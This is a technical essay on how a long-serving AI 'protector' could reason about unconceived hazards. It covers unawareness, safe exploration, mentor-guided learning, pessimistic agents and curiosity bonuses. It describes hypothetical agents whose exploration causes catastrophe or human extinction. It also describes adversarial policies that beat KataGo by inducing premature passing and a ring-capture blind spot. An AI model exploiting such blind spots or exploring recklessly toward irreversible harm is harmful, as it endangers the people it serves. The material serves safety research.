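One of their examples is an imaginary tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. It has never missed a day, so its experience fits its belief. Suppose each sunrise adds 10 to the tribe's reward, each prayer subtracts 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Praying forever is then worth 900. If the tribe thinks skipping one prayer would lose only one sunrise, it expects skipping once and then resuming to be worth 891. In fact the sun would rise without any prayers, so never praying would be worth 1,000. A tribe that guessed this value, v*, correctly would therefore skip a prayer if it put the chance of a surprise above 9/109, or about 8 per cent.

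If the agent believed that one missed prayer would end all sunrises, the chance would have to be above 90 per cent. This is the dogmatic prior again, where the agent expected any deviation to lead to hell. Being aware of its own unawareness helps such an agent only if it already has very strong doubts.

The formula therefore replaces the zero with two numbers that no evidence determines. The appeal of a surprise also depends on how good the known options look. A protector whose defences seem to be working well would see little to gain from a surprise, and this is the situation in which a competency trap forms.

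An agent can discover some possibilities without searching for them. In another of the paper's examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding them. The governor expected fewer snakes and got more. The policy looked best under the governor's beliefs, and its failure revealed a possibility those beliefs had left out. A protector could learn about the side effects of its defences in the same way, if they were mild enough to survive.

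### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science have long faced a similar problem, because nobody can list every theory that might explain the evidence. Abner Shimony suggested that scientists assign probabilities to the hypotheses people have seriously proposed and reserve some probability for a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of them is true.

This gives unconceived theories a probability above zero. But Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, and nobody can calculate that for theories nobody has stated. Suppose a protector gives its current model a probability of 90 per cent and the catch-all 10 per cent, then sees something that had a 1 per cent chance under the model. The catch-all's probability falls to zero if the observation was impossible under it, but rises to about 92 per cent if the observation was certain. A protector that can't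 choose between these figures can't tell whether the observation should worry it.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, accept this and represent the catch-all with a set of probability assignments. When somebody proposes a new theory, the agent splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. Old evidence can then support the new theory. A Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth from the start is guaranteed to eventually predict as well as someone who knows it, but one who adds the truth later by this rule loses that guarantee. A forward-looking version of the rule restores a form of the guarantee.

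De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that Bayesianism does not need changing, because the objections to catch-alls fail and becoming aware of something is best understood as learning to distinguish more finely among possibilities one already had. On this view, a protector's catch-all already covered the unconceived hazard, and research only separates that hazard from the other possibilities. This may be the right account of belief, but the protector must still decide what to do before it can tell the hazard apart from the rest.

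### What to believe after a discovery

Once a protector has thought of a new hazard, it has to fit it in among its old beliefs. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they call reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes it as

P₁(E)/P₁(F) = P₀(E)/P₀(F),

where P₀ and P₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are events it already knew about. If a protector thinks the next disaster will be an epidemic with probability 60 per cent and a war with probability 40 per cent, and then gives 10 per cent to a newly conceived kind of accident, the other two fall to 54 and 36. Their ratio is still three to two. The rule doesn't say where the 10 per cent comes from.

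Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that rationality does not always require this, because a discovery can affect the likelihood of some old possibilities more than others. A protector that conceives of a cheap laboratory method for altering viruses, for example, should also think epidemics more likely relative to wars. Halpern and Piermont (2020) add in *Dynamic Awareness* that when someone else makes the agent aware of a possibility, the disclosure may itself be informative. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises the worry that, in strategic settings, the other party may have chosen what to disclose for its effect on the agent, which makes the rule harder to apply. An attacker could point a protector towards a frightening but harmless possibility to draw resources away from a real one.

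Steele and Stefánsson's more useful point for deciding where to search is that agents seem to learn which situations tend to bring surprises, even though each discovery is unexpected. A biologist entering an unexplored cave, for example, expects to find new species without being able to name one.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, working at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Suppose a protector has 200 reports of security incidents, which fall into 40 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

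This works because the order of the reports makes no difference if they are independent draws from a fixed source. A report taken from the file at random has a 12 in 200 chance of being the only one of its kind, so 12 in 200 is also a fair estimate of the chance that the last report was of a new kind. The chance for the next report is almost the same.

A protector can use this method to compare places to search. Suppose a survey of animal viruses finds that 60 of 200 samples belong to kinds seen only once, while a review of software flaws finds two in 200. Further sampling of viruses should then reveal new kinds about 30 times as often. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes a similar use in genetics, where the estimate helps researchers decide how many more genomes to sequence. In fields like these, a protector could also roughly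 estimate its discovery rate, which URMAX had to take as given.

The estimate is imprecise with small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error can be as large as about 0.6/n after n observations. With 200 reports, the typical error can be as large as about 5.5 percentage points, nearly the size of the 6 per cent estimate.

Rare hazards are a worse problem. If every kind of hazard on file has occurred many times, the estimated probability of an unseen kind is zero. But a hazard that turns up in one report in 1,000 has an 82 per cent chance of being absent from 200 reports. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without assumptions about the source, no estimator can be relied on to make its error small relative to the unseen probability. An error that is small in absolute terms can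 therefore be large compared with a small risk.

The method also gives only the total probability of everything unseen. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that such results don't extend to the probability of each unseen event. They also don't measure how much harm each event would do. A protector's 6 per cent might consist of trivial faults or include the end of civilization. The record can't contain any hazard that would have ended it, so the estimate covers survivable surprises at best. And attackers who change their methods, or inventors who create new technologies, are not a fixed source.

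Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, takes a Bayesian approach to the same question, with existential risk and Bostrom's urn of inventions among its motives. The agent cannot form beliefs about objects it has never conceived of, but it can form beliefs about events such as "the next object will be new". If it has seen k kinds in T observations, one family of rules makes the chance of a new kind

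(αk + θ)/(T + θ),

where θ reflects how much novelty the agent expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelty makes it expect more.

If the agent applies this to the 200 reports and 40 kinds with α = 0.3 and θ = 1, the chance of a new kind is about 6.5 per cent. With α = 0 and θ = 1, a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, it is about 0.5 per cent. Both rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism, so that principle gives no basis for choosing between them. They differ even more over long periods. Under De Morgan's rule, a million observations should bring only about 14 kinds in all, and a protector that believed this would soon stop looking.

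Schipper's approach assumes that the order of discoveries doesn't matter, which is hard to defend for technology. Nuclear weapons could not have come before nuclear physics, and each invention makes others possible.

### When expected values become too vague to compare

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from unawareness. It considers altruists who want to do the most good impartially across the whole future. To prefer one action to another on those grounds, they need some reason to think that an ideal reasoner, able to weigh every consequence, would expect it to do better. DiGiovanni argues that our understanding of the consequences is too coarse to provide such a reason. On this account, we can justify only an interval for an action's expected value, and for far-reaching choices the intervals are so wide that we can't rank either action above the other.

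Suppose a protector compares two research programmes, A and B. It can describe outcomes to which it assigns a total probability of 90 per cent, and across these A does better than B by 1 unit on average. For the other 10 per cent, it thinks the average difference could be anything from 20 units in B's favour to 20 in A's. A's overall average advantage could then be anywhere from −1.1 to +2.9 units, so the protector cannot tell which programme is better.

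A would be ahead by 0.9 if the unconceived consequences cancelled out, but DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether they favor A is no reason to think they balance exactly. Discovering a new consideration should also change an agent's view of those it hasn't yet found, so it can no longer assume that they balance. Discoveries may be a biased sample too, because people tend to find the possibilities that interest them.

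The argument doesn't apply to every decision. DiGiovanni allows that intuitive comparisons are trustworthy when an agent understands the mechanisms well and has a record of success in similar cases. A protector may meet both conditions when it repairs a known defence. It would meet neither when comparing ways to search, over thousands of years, for hazards nobody has imagined, since a century without a catastrophe barely counts as a record of success. However, the protector's goal of preventing catastrophes is narrower than doing the most good, which should shrink the intervals somewhat.

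### Can exploring settle the matter?

*The Learning Trap*, an essay by the AI model Claude Fable 5 for a competition of critiques of this argument, replies that the vagueness may be temporary. In its first simulation, agents choose over 500 steps between ten interventions of unknown value and doing nothing. An agent that acts only when acting looks better even on its most pessimistic estimate never acted in 300 runs, so its estimates never improved. Another agent had the same vague beliefs but chose at random among the options it couldn't rule out. It learned from the results and did as well as an ordinary Bayesian. The cautious agent was in something very like a competency trap, with doing nothing as its familiar method.

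In the essay's last model, a familiar domain yields 1 per step for T steps. An unfamiliar one yields 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise causes a single loss of 50 on first contact, after which the agent goes home. Entering it is better on average if

p > 51/(T + 51).

At T = 100 this is about 0.34, and at T = 500 about 0.09. An agent that can say only that p lies between 0.15 and 0.9 therefore cannot decide whether to explore at T = 100. Once T is above 289, however, exploring is better at every value in the interval, so the agent has a clear reason to explore even without a precise estimate of p.

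DiGiovanni replies that the critique misreads the argument as recommending inaction, when the argument only denies that impartial altruism favours any option. Discovering some new considerations is also far from discovering all those that could reverse a verdict. The agent doesn't know T either, and if T could be anything from 100 to 10,000, the comparison is again undecided.

A protector built to serve for thousands of years has more reason than most altruists to assume a long horizon. The possible loss on first contact is a more serious problem. If the protector could lose the whole future, the threshold for p stays at one half however large T is, and an agent whose interval for p runs from 0.15 to 0.9 still can't tell whether p exceeds it. The model also assumes a single mechanism that one visit reveals completely. If a visit might reveal nothing, the threshold would be higher by an amount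 that depends on a discovery rate the protector doesn't know.

The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, withheld the largest prize. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even an agent with vague values can rule some options out. Suppose defence A is worth 10 under one reasonable set of probabilities and 0 under another, defence B is worth 0 and 10 respectively, and a compromise, C, is worth 4 under both. C is never the best option, and tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5 under either set, so the protector has a reason to reject C but still has no reason to prefer A to B.

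## When the first encounter with a hazard may be the last

An agent can learn from its mistakes only if it survives them. The optimists' theorems assume that it will, but an existential hazard violates that assumption even when the agent's hypotheses include the hazard.

### Two worlds and one choice

Leike retells an example by Marcus Hutter with two possible worlds and two actions, α and β. In the first world, choosing α first leads to a reward of 0 forever and choosing β first leads to a reward of 1 forever, whatever the agent does afterward. In the second world, the results are swapped.

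An agent that chooses α has no regret in the second world, but in the first its regret after m periods is m. Choosing β reverses these results, and tossing a coin gives an average regret of m/2 in both worlds. Every policy therefore has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds. The agent learns which world it is in from its first reward, but by then it can't use the knowledge, so more patience or computing power wouldn't help.

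Leike rules out such cases by assuming that the environment is recoverable. The definition compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst policy until time t and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the values the two agents can expect from time t onward shrinks to zero as t grows. Under this assumption, and with a suitable discount function, the regret of an agent that eventually acts optimally grows more slowly than time.

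The assumption is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a mistake leads to ten periods without reward, after which everything returns to normal. An agent with a fixed discount factor of 0.9 loses about 65 per cent of its remaining value whenever it makes this mistake, so for that agent the world isn't recoverable. If the agent grows more patient over time, the ten periods matter less and the world becomes recoverable, but human extinction remains unrecoverable however patient the agent becomes.

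Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the true world can have large regret. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while another gives 0.4 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second action's total discounted reward is only 0.8, so the optimal agent takes the 1 and then misses out on 0.4 per period forever.

### Agents that try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard than low regret. It requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in an irrecoverable state can still meet it. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that pursuing this standard is disastrous.

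Suppose the agent has tried some dangerous sequence of actions nine times and gained nothing. Some computable world matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth try. An agent that must eventually act optimally in every computable world can't ignore this possibility, so it tries a tenth time. The same argument applies to every later try. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 tries is about 0.7 per cent.

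The proof shows that if nothing in the true world brings near-maximal reward forever, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a powerful agent in the real world would normally have some way of destroying itself. The theorem holds for any event, including a protector causing human extinction. In that case, the second outcome might be welcome if people had become too widely spread or too well defended for any accident to kill them all. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that this would happen before extinction.

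The result applies to agents such as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, which add exploration to fix incomplete learning. It doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal and could never find out.

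### How little a safe record proves

A protector might hope that a long enough history without disaster would settle whether its present course is safe. Suppose the yearly risk p is constant, and the protector initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of surviving N years is (1 − p)ᴺ, and its average over all values of p is 1/(N + 1). After 10,000 safe years, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore

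(1/11,001) / (1/10,001) = 10,001/11,001,

or about 91 per cent. That leaves a 9 per cent chance of disaster in the next 1,000 years, and a 50 per cent chance in the next 10,000.

A prior that gives more weight to very low risks lowers the figure, but not enormously. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice whose density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), the chance of disaster in the next 1,000 years is still about 4.7 per cent. Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same, but a record from before a technology was invented is little evidence about the risk afterwards.

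### What survivors can't see

The record may also be biased, because nobody is left to record the worst outcomes. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a single destructive event, such as a giant volcanic eruption. Suppose 1,000 similar planets each have an even chance of such an eruption, and observers later exist on every planet that escapes but on only one in ten of those that are hit. Then 500 planets that escaped and 50 that were hit have observers. Observers on only 9 per cent of these 550 planets would find traces of an eruption, although the true chance was 50 per cent.

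The paper measures this bias with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", the ratio of the true probability to the apparent one, which is 5.5 here. The deadlier the event, the larger the ratio. If the event always prevents observers from appearing, any observers who do exist will find no such event in their past, however likely it was. This gap in the evidence is called the anthropic shadow.

How far to discount survival as evidence of safety is disputed. If survival were no evidence at all, a protector that started with a uniform prior over its yearly risk of destruction would still put that risk at one half after 10,000 safe years, which is hard to believe. A protector that begins its service on a known date can reasonably treat its own survival as a sign that the risk is low. Anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because observers only see histories they could have survived, matters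 more for the geological and historical record the protector inherits, which it would have to use to estimate the risk of the largest natural catastrophes.

Some evidence can avoid the bias. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers events that could destroy the Earth or even the observable universe, such as empty space shifting to a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. Some people feared that collisions at a particle accelerator in Brookhaven might set one off. The Earth's survival so far is weak reassurance, because no observer could have found otherwise, but the Earth's formation date is informative. If such events struck once every billion years on average, a planet that formed three billion years later than another would be only about a twentieth as likely to last until it had observers. Most observers would then live on planets that formed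 early, so a late formation date for the Earth suggests that the events are rarer than that.

This puts an upper limit on how often nature produces such catastrophes. It doesn't limit those that only technology can produce.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that can't learn safely by trial and error could ask someone who already knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

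The agent never observes how risky an action was. It can learn only from the mentor, and it assumes that what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Formally, using the mentor's answer from another situation lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

They prove that this isn't enough. If the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, which means that the agent almost certainly doesn't survive, though the mentor certainly would have.

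The proof adds up many tiny risks. Suppose there are a million rounds, and each situation is a random point on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the agent can't use the answer for one section to infer the answer for the next. With L = 1, the wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and on average a 1 in 40,000 chance. An agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

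The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It can use an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and ask the mentor whenever a situation is too far from any in which the mentor has already recommended the predicted action. Learning makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each one small. As the number of rounds grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero.

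The first of these is a strong guarantee because it limits the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average chance per round. It doesn't mean a given agent becomes safer as it ages. The threshold for asking depends on how long the agent expects to serve, so an agent with a longer task is more cautious from the start.

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore extend the result to reward in Markov decision processes that never restart and may contain irrecoverable states. They call Hutter's example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They compare the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so ending up in hell counts against the agent even if it then does as well as anyone could there.

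They prove that any algorithm with the earlier guarantee also earns nearly as much reward per period as the mentor. Because the agent never sees the risks, the guarantee has to hold whatever counts as a catastrophe. An agent that meets it must therefore stay close to the states the mentor would have reached, so it earns similar rewards.

Both quantities fall very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. The table leaves out constant factors.

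| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of a million rounds spent asking | Rounds needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A protector would need far more than ten numbers to describe the state of the world. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that an initial set of data could reduce the need to ask. They acknowledge that the algorithm must measure the distance between situations perfectly, and that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

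Local generalization is a demanding assumption. On Nielsen's imaginary planet, where sand can burn, a spark just too weak to light the sand is harmless, while a slightly stronger one ends the world. Plaut and colleagues would reply that a good description of the two sparks would place them far apart, but building that description would require someone to know the threshold already.

### Who could mentor a superintelligence?

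All these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would eventually have caused a catastrophe, an agent with no regret may cause one too. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor for it is almost perfectly safe.

People are the obvious candidates to guide a protector. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out certain dangerous sequences of actions because they are too complex and unfamiliar, even if that person wouldn't recognize the danger. A protector is therefore safer asking people what they would do than asking them whether its own plan is safe. But in unfamiliar situations, it would then do only what people would have done. People built the Castle Bravo bomb and miscalculated its yield, so a protector that copied them faithfully would have done the same.

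An older AI with a proven policy could also serve as a mentor. But the evidence that its policy works would presumably be a long record without catastrophe, which is weaker than it seems.

An agent can sometimes become better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then eventually earn the best possible reward, even if the mentor's actions are usually mediocre. The result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses. Under these conditions, a protector could surpass cautious human mentors who occasionally took the best action. The conditions aren't met if the best defence is one that nobody has conceived of, because a human mentor then has no chance of demonstrating it.

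### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the agent's own decisions. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and selects them, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

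Suppose the present defence is worth 0.6. A new one is worth 0.9 with probability 90 per cent, 0.7 with probability 7 per cent, and permanently nothing with probability 3 per cent. At β = 0.95, the agent keeps only the first two models, which cover 97 per cent of its belief. The worst result in those models is 0.7, so it adopts the new defence and accepts a 3 per cent chance of ruin. At β = 0.98, it has to include the third model, so it stays with the present defence.

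Since a pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, this one also has a mentor. It lets the mentor decide when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every action might be worth nothing. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less often.

The safety theorem applies to any event that has never happened. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause it. Nobody needs to describe the event to the agent or even be able to recognize it, as long as checking for it isn't too complex for the agent's class of models.

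For any such event, the proof uses an altered copy of the true world in which all rewards are zero forever once the event happens. The two worlds look identical until then, so no evidence can make the altered one less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the altered world always stays among the models the agent considers, and causing the event has zero value in that world. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

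The necessary β can be very close to 1. The theorem's failure probability is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the altered world. If that prior is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee success with 99 per cent probability.

The altered world is almost the same as the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Cohen and Hutter make their agent guard against such a hell whenever it considers something unprecedented, and here this is a safety feature because it keeps the protector from causing a new kind of catastrophe. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. The first use of a better defence is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic protector will probably never be the first to use it and will stay in a competency trap.

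This doesn't stop all improvement. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. It can exploit patterns in familiar actions that people overlook, which may be very valuable. But new methods have to come from the mentor, whom the agent consults less and less.

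### Hazards that arrive anyway

Caution of this kind makes sense when the danger lies in the agent's own actions. If nobody builds a certain weapon or runs a certain experiment, the catastrophe it would cause doesn't happen. But asteroids, natural pandemics and other people's inventions can cause harm even if the agent does nothing.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem gives no protection against these hazards. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit and no action can prevent it. Every action is worth nothing in the altered world, so the agent defers to the mentor. The theorem remains true because the catastrophe happens while the mentor is in charge. If an untried method could deflect the asteroid, a very pessimistic agent would still consider a world in which using that method was ruinous. It would either not try to deflect the asteroid or, if that also looked worthless, ask the mentor.

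For such hazards, the protector has to weigh the risk of a trial against the risk of remaining ignorant. Suppose the background risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per year, roughly what the uniform prior implies after 10,000 safe years. A dangerous experiment would permanently halve it, but has a probability q of causing a catastrophe itself. Over T years, the experiment improves the chance of survival if

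q < 1 − e^(−T/20,000).

The protector should accept a q of up to about 5 per cent if its horizon is 1,000 years, and up to about 39 per cent if it is 10,000 years. A long horizon therefore favours exploration even when mistakes are fatal, provided the background risk is real and the experiment reduces it. If the protector is wrong about either condition, it may destroy humanity for nothing. It also can't estimate the background risk very precisely from a safe record.

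### Learning without meeting the hazard

The strongest reply to this argument is that one can learn about a catastrophe without experiencing it. The Manhattan Project's physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere before they tested a bomb. A protector could explore through simulations, ordinary science, studies of near misses and contained trials. It would then make its mistakes where it could recover from them, and the optimists' theorems might apply again.

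This is a good reply, and simulation may be the most powerful part of it. A simulation can reveal a hazard that nobody put into it, as long as it includes the laws that produce the hazard. If the inhabitants of the imaginary planet knew the chemistry of magnesium and carbon dioxide, a simulation could show them that their sand would burn, even if nobody had ever thought of fire. Many hazards that people haven't conceived of probably also follow from known laws whose consequences nobody has worked out. A superintelligence should be extremely good at working them out. But a simulation repeats any error in the laws it starts from, so a more careful simulation of the Castle Bravo bomb would have repeated the mistake about lithium-7.

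Science can correct the laws themselves. A laboratory measurement of lithium-7 under neutron bombardment would have revealed that mistake. For this to work, the same law must govern both the harmless measurement and the catastrophe, and the protector must have some reason to choose that measurement over countless others. The reason can come from an existing hypothesis or from a general policy of checking untested assumptions in the models, although how often such a policy would succeed is again unknown.

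Learning from near misses requires a model of how small incidents become large ones. Suppose a protector has seen 20 near misses in 200 years. It can estimate fairly well that they happen about once a decade. But if all 20 ended harmlessly and it began with a uniform prior on the chance of escalation, it should put the chance that the next one escalates at 1 in 22. That implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 220, and the true risk could easily be a hundred times lower. To do better, the protector has to understand what stopped each incident. It must also recognize near misses, which is difficult if it doesn't know what disaster they could have led to. Plaut and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to learn from nonfatal harm, as when a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

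Contained trials come closest to ordinary exploration. Cohen and colleagues list methods of safe exploration, including one in which the agent takes only actions from which it can probably return to its current state. The agent therefore needs a model of what it can undo. On the imaginary planet, a chemist could light a few grains of sand in a sealed vessel and learn everything that mattered, but only if the vessel could withstand the heat of a fire nobody there had ever seen.

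The danger must also be noticeable on a small scale. In Nielsen's example of the two inert lumps, it hardly is. Each lump is below the size at which a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself, so someone who handled them separately for years would notice nothing alarming. The lumps do give a warning by emitting more and more neutrons as they approach that size, but only someone who already suspected a chain reaction would think to count them.

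## What trained systems show about exploration and blind spots

A program that loses a game can start again, so it can run an unlimited number of contained trials. If trained systems still explore badly in games, the danger of fatal mistakes can't be the reason. None of these systems is an ideal Bayesian agent, but their failures show which parts of good exploration are hard to build and whether greater capability makes those parts easier to build.

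### Rewarding the unfamiliar

The simplest exploration bonuses depend on how often the agent has visited a state. In a video game the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, so counting visits doesn't work. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the count with a prediction error.

Their method uses two neural networks that both take the current screen as input. One has fixed random weights and turns the screen into a list of meaningless numbers. The other is trained to predict those numbers on the screens the agent has seen so far. Its error is larger on new screens, and the agent receives that error as extra reward, which fades as a screen becomes familiar.

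The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. An agent that moves at random escapes the first room only once every few million steps. With the bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human. Another version, trained without the game's points, still found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. The agent beat the average human on only two of five other hard games, and on Pitfall! it never found a positive reward.

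Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rarely finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works only once. To open the last two doors, the agent has to save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for opening easier doors. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make the agent try this. An ideal Bayesian agent that gave a reasonable probability to something valuable behind the last doors would have compared using a key right away with saving it, and planned accordingly.

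Once the agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates, a habit that would be alarming in a protector. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous states are hard to reach and so stay unfamiliar. They also let the expected bonus continue past "game over" because this made the agent explore more, so an agent trained this way would treat its own destruction as a minor interruption.

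### The noisy television

Many earlier methods rewarded an agent for errors in predicting what would happen next. Such an agent could watch television static forever, because the next pattern is always unpredictable.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen without a television. An agent with this kind of bonus averaged only 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near the doorway the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the numbers it has to predict depend only on the current screen.

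A more capable predictor would not solve the problem. Suppose an agent can toss either of two coins. It knows that the first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss of either coin brings one bit of surprise. For the second coin, that toss also reveals which kind of coin it is, so later tosses bring no surprise. The agent learns nothing about the world from tossing the fair coin, but every toss still brings one bit of surprise, so an agent that seeks surprise will toss it forever.

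Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a general version of this for a Bayesian predictor in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026). The predictor's expected surprise equals the information it gains plus the randomness that would remain even if it knew exactly how the environment worked. That randomness doesn't shrink as the agent learns, and noise may even become relatively more attractive as everything else becomes predictable.

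An ideal Bayesian agent would stop watching the static once it was confident that no pattern on the screen could affect its decisions. For the same reason, it would ignore facts it could learn but never use, which an agent that maximized information gain would still collect.

### Rewarding progress

An older idea is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. An agent watching static would then earn nothing, because its predictions don't improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still describes the noisy television as an open problem and proposes a practical version of this idea. The agent updates its model of the environment at intervals. A second network estimates the error the previous version of the model would have made, and the reward is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current model's error. If the error falls from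 0.5 to 0.4, the reward is about 0.22. If it stays at 0.5, the reward is zero.

One of their tests used a simulated car in a hilly landscape. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| What the agent receives a reward for | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
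|---|---|---|
| Improvement in its predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on features it can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding progress worked best with noise but not without it, so protection against noise meant giving up some performance in noise-free settings. Hou and colleagues note that random network distillation needs huge amounts of data before it can filter out noise, which may explain why its performance also dropped with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, their method reached meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

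An agent rewarded for learning progress may ignore a signal that has a pattern, because a pattern too complex for the agent's model looks the same as random noise. This weakness matters more for a protector than for a game player. A protector would make no progress on an attacker's encrypted messages until it broke the cipher, so it would ignore them just as it would noise.

Elmoznino and colleagues also ask whether a large sequence model, which learns from its input without further training, could supply a perfect curiosity reward. They prove that no reward computed from finitely many of its predictions equals the information gain in every Markov decision process. When the results of experiments don't depend on the current state, however, a reward based on how much an observation improves later predictions approaches the information gain over long sequences. Many of a protector's actions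 would change its circumstances, which puts it in the harder, state-dependent case.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. To choose a move, it combines a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of this search in "visits".

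In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and ending with the latest one using a lot of search. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack got KataGo to end the game too early by passing, and a simple rule against passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the protected program. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before the capture.

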